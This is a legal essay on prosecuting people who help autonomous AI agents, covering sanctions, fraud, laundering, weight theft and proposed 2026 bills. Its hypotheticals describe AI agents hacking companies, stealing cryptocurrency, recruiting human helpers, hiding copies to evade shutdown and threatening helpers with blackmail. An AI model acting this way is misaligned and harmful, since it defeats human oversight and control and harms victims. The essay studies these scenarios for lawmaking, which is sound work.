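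A sanctions programme that began in 2015 targets serious cyberattacks from abroad, including thefts for profit. An agent that breaks into companies to steal cryptocurrency could therefore give grounds for sanctions, even though it couldn't meet the definition of terrorism. A person who willfully breaches sanctions faces up to 20 years in prison. Because the breach must be willful, Dana would have a defence if she did not know that her dealings were illegal, but the Treasury can impose civil penalties without proving that she knew anything.

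The Treasury has already tried to sanction Tornado Cash, software that runs without anyone in charge. It is a *mixer*, a service that makes cryptocurrency hard to trace by letting users deposit coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. *Smart contracts*, programs stored on a blockchain, run it automatically. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to alter or remove the main contracts, so nobody could turn them off anymore.

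In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, some of it for North Korean hackers. Six users, who said they wanted privacy for lawful reasons, challenged the decision. A federal judge in Texas ruled against them, finding that the founders, developers and token-holders who ran the project formed an association that the Treasury could sanction, and that the smart contracts were the association's property.

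The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024. The 1977 Act lets the government block property, and the court held that property must be something a person can own. Owners can normally exclude other people, but nobody could stop anyone from using these smart contracts, and North Korean hackers could still use them after the sanctions. The court accepted that this left a gap in the law but said Congress would have to fill it.

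The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025. In April the judge in Texas declared the original decision unlawful and barred the department from enforcing it. The government continued its criminal case against one of the developers, Roman Storm, even though one charge was conspiring to violate the same 1977 Act.

*Van Loon* offers AI agents limited protection from sanctions, because most of what an agent uses is ordinary property. Somebody owns the server it runs on and can unplug it, and the file containing the underlying model may be a company's most valuable secret. Cryptocurrency in a wallet can also have an owner. An agent would resemble the Tornado Cash contracts only if its copies ran on a network that nobody could shut down, and even then the Treasury could block other property connected with it.

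The larger obstacle is that a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. An AI agent without legal personality cannot own the $400,000 it gives Dana. If anyone has a claim to the money, it is the companies that lost it. The Texas judge's reasoning does not help the Treasury here, because he found an association of *people* behind the software. If no human directs the agent, there may be no such association for the Treasury to name.

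The Treasury could still name the agent's human helpers abroad. If Marcus opened his bank accounts in Cyprus, it might list him for assisting cyberattacks, provided the programme's rules covered attacks by software. Americans would then have to stop dealing with him, and Dana could commit an offence by sending dollars to his accounts. Listing him would hinder the agent, and the Treasury would not have to decide what an AI agent is. The restrictions would not apply to Dana if she dealt only with the agent.

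### Objections to these laws

Critics have argued for decades that the material-support laws punish speech and good intentions. The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* said that words such as "training" and "personnel" were too vague for anyone to know what they forbade. According to Doyle's summary, Chief Justice Roberts replied that people whose own conduct the statute plainly covers cannot complain that it might be unclear in somebody else's case. Teaching members of a terrorist group to use international law was plainly training, and Congress had added definitions to narrow the terms.

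The plaintiffs also argued that teaching people to pursue their aims peacefully is exactly the kind of speech the First Amendment should protect. The government replied that any help frees resources for violence, makes the group look more legitimate, and can harm relations with the country under attack. The majority agreed and added that a group might use what it learned about international law to manipulate and delay. Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, did not see how teaching a group to petition the United Nations could free resources for violence. He would have required proof that the defendant knew or intended that the help would further terrorism.

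Breyer has the stronger argument about lessons, but it would not help Dana much, because servers and dollars are fungible and people don't rent servers as a form of protest. If Dana believed that AI systems have a right to be free, she could publish essays saying so, even about a designated AI system. Her legal position would be less clear if she consulted the system. If it drafted an essay and asked her to post it, she might be coordinating her advocacy with it, and if she prepared its legal arguments, she might be giving it expert advice.

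Sanctions law is more lenient about conversation than material-support law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value and most trade in informational materials. It would probably be lawful to talk to a sanctioned AI agent but not to pay for its server time.

The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, also objects that courts give designations only limited, deferential review, and that the government may rely on secret evidence the designated organization never sees. Courts have nonetheless held that due process does not require letting defendants challenge the designation at trial. One reason they give for upholding the scheme is that Congress told the Secretary of State what findings to make. That reason is less satisfying for an AI system, which could not appeal its designation as an organization can.

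AI agents would also be hard to designate because they can be copied, which also makes them hard to punish. If the government listed a single agent, Dana could say she had helped a different copy. If it listed the underlying model, the ban might cover millions of customers who pay to use the same model for homework and spreadsheets.

Researchers could also be at risk, because § 2339B does not require any intent to further a crime. A scientist who kept a copy of a designated agent running in order to study it could be giving it material support. The statute lets the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, approve some kinds of help in advance, but only personnel, training and expert advice. Server time is none of these, so the scientist could not get approval to pay for the computer the agent ran on.

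## Crimes the helper commits alone

Terrorism and sanctions laws will not cover most people who help an AI agent. It is simpler for prosecutors to leave the break-ins aside and charge the helper with what she did herself. If Dana lies to a hosting company to get a server, the lie can be a crime even if nobody else has committed one.

This works for only some kinds of help. The most likely charges are below, with the maximum prison term for a first offence in brackets.

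| What the helper does | US federal charge | English counterpart | Main elements | Needs someone else's crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to a server company | Wire fraud (20 years) | Fraud by false representation (10 years) | US: an important lie, told to obtain money or property, and an interstate or foreign message. England: a dishonest lie meant to bring a gain or cause a loss | No |
| Uses another person's identity | Aggravated identity theft (2 years, added to the other sentence) | Possessing an identity document with improper intent (10 years) | US: using a real person's identity without authority during a listed felony. England: having someone else's document and meaning to use it as proof of identity | No, because the felony can be the helper's own |
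| Passes on a password | Trafficking in passwords (1 year) | Unauthorised access to computer material (2 years) | US: transferring a password with intent to defraud. England: using a computer to enable access that she knows is unauthorised | Not expressly |
| Converts stolen funds | Money laundering (20 years) | Converting criminal property (14 years) | US: proceeds of a listed crime, knowledge that they came from a felony, and a purpose such as concealment. England: criminal property, and knowledge or suspicion | Yes, unless her own crime produced the money |
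| Transfers money as a business | Unlicensed money transmission (5 years) | Running an unregistered cryptoasset business (2 years) | A business that needed a licence or registration and had none | No |
| Hides or destroys records | Concealing or destroying records (20 years) | Perverting the course of justice (life) | An act of concealment or destruction, meant to obstruct an investigation | No |
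| Hides the offender | Accessory after the fact (usually half the principal's maximum) | Assisting an offender (up to 10 years) | A completed offence, knowledge or belief that someone is guilty of it, and help meant to prevent arrest or trial | Yes |
| Copies model weights | Theft of trade secrets (10 years) | Fraud by abuse of position (10 years) | US: taking a secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that this will injure the owner. England: dishonestly abusing a position of financial trust, meaning to gain or cause loss | No |

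### Lies, borrowed names and passwords

Dana rented the servers in her own name and paid for them, which is not fraud in itself. But if the hosting company asked on its form who would control the servers and why, and she answered that she was setting up a photography website, federal prosecutors could consider wire fraud.

Dana could reply that the company received its full price and lost nothing. The US Supreme Court made that defence much weaker in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A contractor had won repainting work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Court held that a lie told to obtain someone's money can be fraud even if the liar does not mean to leave the victim poorer. Dana's better argument is that the hosting company, unlike the victim in that case, did not hand over money. It only let her use its computers, which a court might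 not regard as "property".

Liability under England's Fraud Act 2006 depends more on what Dana hoped to achieve. If she is paid, she lies so that she can keep earning her 15%, which is an intended gain. If she is unpaid, she gains nothing, so the prosecutor would have to show that she meant her lie to expose the agent's next victims to a loss.

Identity charges are a poor fit when helpers use their own names. If Dana photographs her passport so that the agent can pass an exchange's identity check, she has not used another person's identity, so the natural charge is fraud on the exchange. If she instead sends her cousin's passport without asking, American law adds a mandatory two years to her sentence for the fraud.

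The case is harder if Priya sends the agent her employer's login. The American offence defines trafficking partly as a transfer "to another", so her lawyer could argue that software is not "another". In England, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act covers a person who makes a computer perform a function in order to enable unauthorised access, and sending the login from her phone might be enough. But the Act describes unauthorised access as access "by any person", so her lawyer could argue that software is not a "person".

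The case of Christina Chapman, who ran a "laptop farm" at her home in Arizona, is a good model for charging a helper with fraud and identity offences. North Korean programmers had obtained remote jobs by posing as Americans, and their employers sent the work computers to her. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how she kept the computers running so that the work seemed to come from the United States, and labelled each one with a company and a stolen identity. She shipped 49 devices abroad, including several packages to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She also forged payroll cheques, received wages in her own accounts and sent the money overseas. The scheme defrauded 309 American businesses and two foreign ones, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million.

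Chapman pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. The judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay a judgment of $176,850.

If the remote workers had been AI agents, and Chapman had dealt with no other human, both conspiracy charges would have been at risk of failing. But she deceived the employers herself, so prosecutors could have charged her with wire fraud rather than conspiracy. The wages would have been the proceeds of her own fraud, so prosecutors could have charged her with laundering too.

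Chapman claimed she did not know that a sanctioned country was involved (Fortune, 2025). None of her three charges required that knowledge.

### Money that an AI stole

Converting the $400,000 looks like Dana's most obvious crime, and it is probably the task for which the agent needs her most. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) explains that anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can hold cryptocurrency at an address that no bank can freeze. Governments have more control over the exchanges and cash machines that turn it into ordinary money, and often require them to identify their customers. An agent can try to avoid these checks by using a badly run exchange or a mixer, but using a helper with a real passport is simpler.

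Under the U.S. federal money laundering statute, Dana is guilty only if she knows that the money came from some kind of felony, though she need not know which. The money must also actually be the proceeds of a crime on a long list, which includes the federal hacking offences. If software cannot commit those offences, the $400,000 may not be the proceeds of any crime, even though the companies have plainly lost it.

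English law raises the same problem. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, criminal property is "a person's benefit" from conduct that "constitutes an offence". A prosecutor would stress that the Act also makes it immaterial who carried out the conduct, but this probably means only that the offender's identity does not matter. *Money laundering*, a 2021 textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, cites a Privy Council ruling that the prosecution must prove that somebody committed the earlier offence, though nobody need have been convicted of it.

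Prosecutors often need very little evidence to prove that money came from crime. A jury may convict if that is the only sensible inference, as it might be for two people boarding a plane to Iran with £1,184,670 in cash. A jury could draw the same inference about Dana if she had $400,000 that she couldn't explain. But her chat log indicates that an AI took the money and no human was involved. The log is therefore both the best evidence of her knowledge and her best evidence that there was no earlier offence.

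English law is stricter about the launderer's state of mind, because suspicion is enough. In *Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal said that a defendant suspects something if she thinks there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. If the agent tells Dana that the coins are rewards for finding security flaws, and she half believes it, she may have the guilty mind for laundering in England but not in the United States.

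People who only lend a bank account are also at risk in England. In *Fazal* (2009), a man gave a friend his bank details, debit card and PIN, and the friend used the account to collect payments for goods that did not exist. The man said he had not used the account, but the Court of Appeal upheld his convictions for converting criminal property. Marcus could be liable on the same basis for handing his logins to the agent. A related offence, which covers arrangements that help "another person" to obtain or keep criminal property, would fit his case less well because an AI agent is not a person. A court has also held that the other person must be identifiable, as Oxford University Press notes.

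*Walters -v- Lunt and Another*, the case of the seven-year-old and the tricycle, suggests how a helper might be convicted even if whoever took the property is not legally a thief. Lord Goddard said that the magistrates could still convict the parents of stealing the tricycle themselves. They had kept it when their son brought it home, and he thought it would be easy to show that they believed they could find the owner. The Theft Act 1968 has a similar rule for someone who comes by property without stealing it and later deals with it as if she owned it. Dana knows that the coins belong to the companies the agent robbed, so if she sells them, she is arguably a thief herself, whether or not the agent is one.

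Dana's own theft could also serve as the underlying crime that a laundering charge would otherwise lack, but only if the theft came first, because property must already be the proceeds of a crime before anyone can launder it. If Dana steals the coins through the same sale that turns them into dollars, the sale is probably not laundering, but sending the dollars on to Marcus would be.

The United States has no general federal law against theft, but Dana may still commit a federal crime when she sells the coins. The exchange will probably ask where they came from. If she lies, she may commit wire fraud, because the exchange pays her dollars for coins that the robbed companies may be able to reclaim. Those dollars are then the proceeds of her own fraud. Justia's *Engaging in monetary transactions in property derived from specified unlawful activity* (2022) sets out a second laundering offence,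 which covers transactions of more than $10,000 in such proceeds, even if no one tries to hide them.

The main American statute also allows stings, in which a federal officer merely represents the money as the proceeds of a listed crime. An officer could pose as a runaway AI agent and ask Dana to convert government money. The officer would be wise to tell her that a human hacker stole it, since the proceeds of a break-in by software might not count as the proceeds of a crime.

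### Moving money without a licence

Running a money-transfer business without the necessary licence or registration is a separate federal offence. The maximum sentence is five years, according to Justia's *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses* (2022). If the charge is based on the lack of a licence, it doesn't matter where the money came from.

Dana may not have a "business", however. Under the statute, as printed in FindLaw's *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses*, money transmitting includes transfers "on behalf of the public", and her only client is a piece of software. The charge would suit someone who advertised a cash-out service and took orders from dozens of agents and people. Another version of the offence covers funds that the defendant knows came from a crime, but that again depends on whether the agent's break-ins are crimes.

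Roman Storm's trial shows why prosecutors like to have this charge available. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, the mixer that the Treasury had tried to sanction. Prosecutors accused him of three conspiracies, and on 6 August 2025, according to Willkie (2025), the jury reached these results:

- Conspiracy to commit money laundering: no unanimous verdict.
- Conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business: guilty.
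- Conspiracy to violate sanctions: no unanimous verdict.

In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said that Storm knew the service was moving more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. He kept it running even after the FBI publicly blamed North Korean hackers for a theft whose proceeds were passing through it. He and his co-founders took more than $12 million in profits. But the jury agreed on only one count, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

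Storm asked the trial judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the other two counts. A ruling on another mixer may help prosecutors. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, and found his conduct sufficiently linked to the city where he was tried. Storm lived in Washington state but was tried in New York.

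The case is only a partial model for Dana's, because Storm's co-founders and the hackers whose money he moved were human. His supporters fear that such charges will punish programmers for what strangers do with their software. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, tried to reassure them. Just Security quotes him as saying that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". This would help someone who publishes a wallet program that AI agents happen to use, but not Dana, who knew where her client's money came from.

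### Hiding the agent

The charges for harbouring a fugitive don't fit Dana if she moves the agent to a computer in her garage when the FBI starts looking for it, although she has done roughly what people mean by the phrase. The federal statute on accessories after the fact refers to helping "the offender" to avoid "his apprehension, trial or punishment", and nobody can arrest or try an AI agent. The separate federal offence of hiding someone from arrest covers a "person" for whom there is a warrant. In England, section 4 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 applies where "a person has committed a relevant offence". These charges would be available if Dana hid the agent to protect a human user who had ordered the break-ins.

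Prosecutors would do better to treat the computer in the garage as evidence. A federal statute passed after the Enron accounting scandal punishes anyone who knowingly conceals or destroys a record or "tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a fisherman had not broken this law by throwing undersized fish overboard, because the law covers only objects used to record or preserve information. A server plainly qualifies. The FBI can investigate a break-in before anyone knows whether a human was behind it, so Dana can be guilty even if no human was. She can also be guilty if she deletes her messages to the agent to obstruct the investigation.

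The English offence of perverting the course of justice is just as useful. A conviction requires an act that tends to pervert the course of justice and an intention to do so, but it doesn't require proof that the crime under investigation took place.

### An insider who copies the model

A helper who works for an AI developer could do far more than rent a server. For example, they might copy a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

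The obvious American charge is hacking, but it may fail if the employee's job gave her access to the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the hacking statute, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose.

Theft of trade secrets fits better, though it covers only weights that the developer has kept secret, not ones it has published. The prosecutor must show that the employee meant the secret to bring an economic benefit to "anyone other than the owner". That is easy if a rival is paying her, but much harder if she gives the copy only to the AI because she believes AI systems have a right to be free. Software may not count as "anyone", and freedom is not an economic benefit. The prosecutor could argue that the AI will earn money with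 its new copy, or could charge wire fraud, since the Supreme Court has long treated confidential business information as property.

English courts do not treat information as property that a person can steal. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who had read an examination paper in advance was not guilty of stealing the information in it. But an employee who is allowed to run a model but not copy it may be guilty of unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act if she copies it, because the House of Lords has held that permission for one kind of access does not necessarily cover another. Fraud by abuse of position may be the stronger charge against an idealist who seeks no personal gain, because an intention to cause the employer a loss is enough. The offence applies to someone whose job is to safeguard her employer's financial interests.

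### Clean money and the wrong sentences

All these charges depend on Dana doing something dishonest or handling tainted money. If she uses her salary to rent a server in her own name, makes no false statement to the hosting company and lets the agent run, there is no fraud or laundering to charge. The same is true if she runs it on a computer she already owns.

The agent could also have earned its money lawfully. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that promoted a joke cryptocurrency until its own holding of the coin was worth more than $1 million. Converting lawfully earned coins into dollars is not laundering, whatever the agent plans to do with the dollars.

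One part of the American laundering statute does cover clean money. It applies to anyone who sends funds into or out of the United States intending to promote a listed crime. Just Security quotes a Justice Department jury instruction that counts making the crime easier as promoting it. Dana might therefore commit an offence by paying a hosting company in Frankfurt but not by paying one in Ohio. Even then, the prosecutor would have to show that the agent's break-ins are crimes. England's Serious Crime Act covers much of this conduct, but American federal law would probably need a new offence to close the gap.

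Where a charge fits, the sentence may depend little on how dangerous the help was. American sentencing guidelines for fraud rely heavily on how much money the victims lost or the defendant meant them to lose. A person who lies to obtain a $40-a-month server for an agent that is designing a pathogen may have caused almost no financial loss. Money isn't the only consideration, though. Kejia Wang, who helped run another set of laptop farms, received 108 months, slightly more than Chapman, although the Justice Department put the revenue from that scheme at more than $5 million, less than a third of hers.

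A judge can also sentence above the guidelines, but not above the statutory maximum. If Priya sends an agent a password to a hospital's computers and then deletes the messages containing it, she faces up to 20 years in prison for deleting the messages and up to one year for passing on the password.

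## Drafting a new offence

A legislature could correct mismatches like this one by creating an offence of helping an AI system, which could also cover the helper who pays for an agent's server out of her salary. The main AI bills that members of Congress and Parliament put forward in the second half of 2026 contain no such offence. Their sponsors were thinking mostly of the companies that build AI, although one American bill is worded so broadly that it might cover Dana.

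### Bills before Congress and Parliament

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban *superintelligence*, which the bill defines in two ways: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An agent that steals cryptocurrency is far from meeting either definition.

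But the bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics. Del Schlangen explains in Reason (November 2026) that no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Another is the capacity to get round restrictions to hack into computers, which Dana's agent plainly has.

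Dana would therefore break this law if she possessed, funded or deployed the agent. She arguably funds it when she pays for its servers, and she possesses or deploys it if she copies it onto a server and starts it running. Converting the $400,000 is harder to count as funding, since the money was never hers to give. Marcus, who opens bank accounts, and Priya, who collects equipment, don't obviously do any of the four things. But if Dana is guilty of possessing the agent, the offence has a human principal, and a prosecutor might be able to charge the other two as her accessories.

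According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so Dana would not need to know that the agent had a forbidden trait, only to have consciously ignored the risk. Sanders and Casar give the maximum as 20 years in prison in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published on 3 September, before they introduced the bill. They compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and they would also punish people who try to "circumvent" the bans. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the 20-year maximum would apply only in some cases, so it is uncertain whether a private helper would face it.

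The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass. Casar has since said that he wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI). Such a bill would be even less relevant to people who rent servers.

Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would regulate AI companies but create no criminal offence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a very large AI model and offer that model to others. They would have to be able to cut off users and shut the model down, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown after such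 an incident. Fines would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders.

If Dana's agent depends on a model that one of these companies hosts, the company could switch it off, but it may be unable to do so if the agent runs from copied weights on a server that Dana rents. Dana's help could therefore defeat the kill switch, and the bill sets no penalty for her.

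The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder still. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write security standards for organizations that use AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most of them, though the bill would push federal contractors to comply. They would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Such a log would help a prosecutor prove what happened, but an agent on a server Dana rented would probably not keep one. Axios adds that other AI bills have made little progress in Congress.

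In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the bill would prohibit the "development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligence, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* adds that the bill would monitor and restrict precursors to superintelligence. "Operation" might cover someone who runs a copy of a superintelligent system at home. The bill would not cover Dana unless her agent were far more capable than it seems.

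The bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that Parliament very rarely passes these because it gives them little time. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were still exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

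Sobel defends the bill in PoliticsHome by arguing that nobody could control a superintelligent AI once it existed, because it would resist shutdown and copy itself. If that is right, threatening to punish its helpers would come too late to do much good. A law against helping would be more useful against weaker agents, which may still need help from someone who has a passport.

### What legal scholars have proposed

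Krook proposes new offences for people who bypass an AI system's safeguards. These would cover a user who removes the protections that stop an agent from hacking, but not Dana, because the agent was already loose when it first wrote to her.

Krook also proposes *strict liability*, which allows conviction without proof of a guilty mind, for users and for the workers that agents hire. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove what a worker knew, but they could then convict the unwitting backpack buyer in Krook's own example. The law could deter him only by making him afraid to work for AI agents, or for any stranger online who might be one. Strict liability is easier to defend for users, since they choose to start an agent and decide what access to give it.

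In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor propose deterring the AI itself instead of looking for someone to blame. They define a hard AI crime as conduct by an AI that would be criminal if a human did it, but for which neither a human nor the AI can legitimately be punished. One example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. The deterrence would come from a system separate from criminal law, with sanctions that count against an action when the AI decides what to do.

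Deterrence works only on a machine that gives weight to the penalty. Either someone has to design it that way, or the authorities have to be able to take away something it is pursuing, such as money. An agent that has escaped from its developer may keep its cryptocurrency where no court can reach it. Dana is a simpler target because she has a guilty mind and a court can reach her bank account, but no law makes her help a crime in itself.

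*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues, suggests another way to fill the gap. It mainly argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings should be designed to obey core parts of the law, including criminal law, even when their users tell them not to. It also argues that the law can impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights. If Congress imposed a duty on agents not to enter computers without permission, an agent that broke in would be breaking the law, and the defence could no longer argue that software has no duties to breach.

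This would not be enough to convict Dana, because the accessory statutes refer to an "offence" rather than a breach of duty. Congress would also have to make it a crime to help an AI system breach one of its duties. If helpers are the only concern, Congress could more simply make it a crime to help an AI agent do something that would be a crime if a person did it.

### Describing the AI system

Such a law can be too broad even if it is limited to dangerous AI, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason points out that both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories have already built.

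The consequences are worse for ordinary people than for the laboratories, because the bill also forbids funding such a system. Someone who pays a monthly subscription for a chatbot that can automate research is arguably funding one. She might also be reckless if she had learned of the risk from the sponsors' press release.

One reply is that the overlap is deliberate, because Sanders and Casar want to stop the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules, and they think current systems are part of the danger. Roll Call reports that Casar also told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems. This reply is coherent when applied to companies, but it does not justify a criminal offence that covers subscribers.

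It is not enough to reply that no prosecutor would bother with her, because people should not have to rely on a prosecutor's good sense to know whether they are criminals. CoinGeek discusses a similar problem with a bill by Senator Josh Hawley on Chinese AI, under which a wilful breach could carry 20 years in prison. On its broadest reading, the bill might cover somebody who downloads the DeepSeek app, though experts thought a long sentence unlikely, and they were probably right. American constitutional law also requires a criminal statute to give fair notice of what it forbids. The bill's definition of a precursor, a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, could be challenged on that ground.

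A drafter could use a numerical threshold instead. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and Lieu's covers those whose computing cost more than $100 million. A company can check whether its system meets such a threshold, but Dana can't find out how many operations it took to train the agent that is writing to her. Small agents can also steal, so a high threshold would acquit some helpers because of the agent's size, regardless of what they did.

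Describing what the system is doing is more promising. Lieu defines a *loss-of-control scenario* as one in which the technology, outside testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This is close to the meaning of "autonomous" used here, and it would usually exclude ordinary chatbots. But it might also cover a shop's customer-service agent that starts offering unapproved discounts. That breadth may be tolerable in a bill that regulates a few very large companies through fines, but an offence punishable by prison needs a more serious element, such as a planned break-in.

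Once the offence requires a planned crime, it may not need to mention autonomy. If it covered only AI systems that no human directed, the prosecutor would have to prove that no human was behind the break-in, whereas an accessory charge may require her to prove that one was. If the evidence left both possibilities open, the jury might have to acquit Dana of both offences, even though she is guilty of one or the other. The new offence should therefore apply whether or not a human directed the agent. It should also apply whether or not Dana thought the agent was human, because otherwise an agent could protect its helpers by lying about what it is.

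England could do most of this with a one-sentence amendment to the Serious Crime Act, providing that an "act", for the purposes of assisting crime, includes an act by an AI system. Congress has no comparable offence to amend, so it would have to write more.

### Choosing the acts and the guilty mind

If Congress copied the broad wording of the material-support statutes, it would not have to predict what agents will need, but the offence would also cover a journalist who pays an agent $20 for an interview. A closed list of money, computing power, access, labour and concealment would give people better notice of what is prohibited and would still cover nearly everything that Dana, Marcus and Priya do.

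The offence should not cover failing to report an agent. An agent seeking helpers could write to thousands of people in an afternoon, and a duty to report would criminalise people who deleted the message as spam.

The harder choice is what the helper must know. A drafter has roughly four options, which can be tried on the parcel man, who suspects that he is forwarding stolen goods:

| The law requires | Is the parcel man guilty? | Main drawback |
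|---|---|---|
| Purpose: he wants the crime to succeed | Probably not | Helpers who are paid and indifferent may escape |
| Knowledge or belief that his help will assist a crime | Only if suspicion has become belief, or a court finds wilful blindness | Workers have a reason to ask few questions |
| Recklessness: he consciously ignores the risk | Probably | It may scare people away from lawful errands |
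| Nothing (strict liability) | Yes | It also covers people who suspect nothing |

If the offence required purpose, the version of Dana who pities the agent could argue that she never wanted anyone to lose money. The case for recklessness is stronger. A worker who is paid five times the usual rate to handle parcels on which the names keep changing has had fair warning, but he could escape liability under a law that required belief if he avoided thinking about it.

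But recklessness depends on what counts as an unreasonable risk, and nobody yet has much experience of working for AI agents. If some agents commit crimes but most want harmless errands done, such as having a cold drink delivered, a cautious worker can't easily tell how much risk is too much. Knowledge or belief is the safer standard for an offence with a long prison sentence. A legislature that wanted to cover the parcel man could add a lesser offence of recklessness, perhaps only for people who run a business of serving agents, since they have more reason and more opportunity to learn whom they serve.

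### Harm, punishment and a way out

If the law required a completed break-in, police who found Dana's server the day before the attack would have to wait or find another charge. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the agent used her server for the attack. If the law required neither actual nor planned harm, it would cover a hobbyist who lets a harmless stray agent run on an old laptop. Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act takes a middle course by requiring only that the helper believes a crime will happen. The same test would suit cases where someone helps an AI agent.

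Requiring even a planned crime may be too demanding when someone helps an agent avoid being shut down. A person who hides a copy of an agent while its developer is trying to shut it down makes it harder for anyone to prevent whatever the agent does next, but she may have no idea what that will be. A legislature could make hiding a copy a separate offence with a lower maximum penalty, provided the person hiding it knows that somebody with legal authority is trying to stop the agent.

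The 20-year maximum in Sanders and Casar's summary may suit a company director who secretly builds a superintelligence, but it is a strange maximum for Priya, who picks up a parcel of computer equipment. The maximum could instead depend on the seriousness of the crime that the helper expected. That would fix the problem in the case of the $40-a-month server for an agent designing a pathogen. American law limits the sentence for an accessory after the fact to half the maximum for the crime, or 15 years where that maximum is life. The same limit, applied to the expected crime, seems a fair starting point for an offence that doesn't require the crime to occur. Whether a longer maximum would deter anyone is a separate question.

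A helper who has second thoughts also needs a reason to come forward. Lieu would have the department consider voluntary disclosure when setting a company's fine, and would excuse minor breaches that the company corrects within 30 days. Individuals usually have to rely on a prosecutor or judge to reward their cooperation, and a fixed rule would be easier to trust.

Leniency for people who confess matters more when the other party is an AI agent. The agent has a record of everything Dana wrote to it. If she tries to leave, it can threaten to send that record to the police, and the threat is strongest when she would be punished just as severely for confessing as for being caught. A promise of leniency weakens that threat. In price-fixing cases, the US Justice Department has long offered immunity to the first company that confesses, which gives each member of a cartel a reason to confess before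 the others do. Dana may be the agent's only helper, with no one else to confess first, so the law would have to set a deadline. It could require her to come forward before she learns of an investigation. It could also require her to give up her $60,000, because otherwise she could work for the agent for a year, then confess and keep the money.

### Helpers and victims in different countries

Dana could live in Ohio, rent servers in Frankfurt and help an agent rob a company in Leeds. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise, so drafters should specify where the new offence applies. It could cover help given in the country, help directed at victims there, and help given by citizens abroad. England's Computer Misuse Act already applies to some hacking by British nationals in other countries, if it is also a crime there.

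The main weakness of a new offence is extradition, which most treaties allow only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. An AI agent that needs someone to convert its cryptocurrency therefore has a reason to recruit in countries that have not made it a crime to help.

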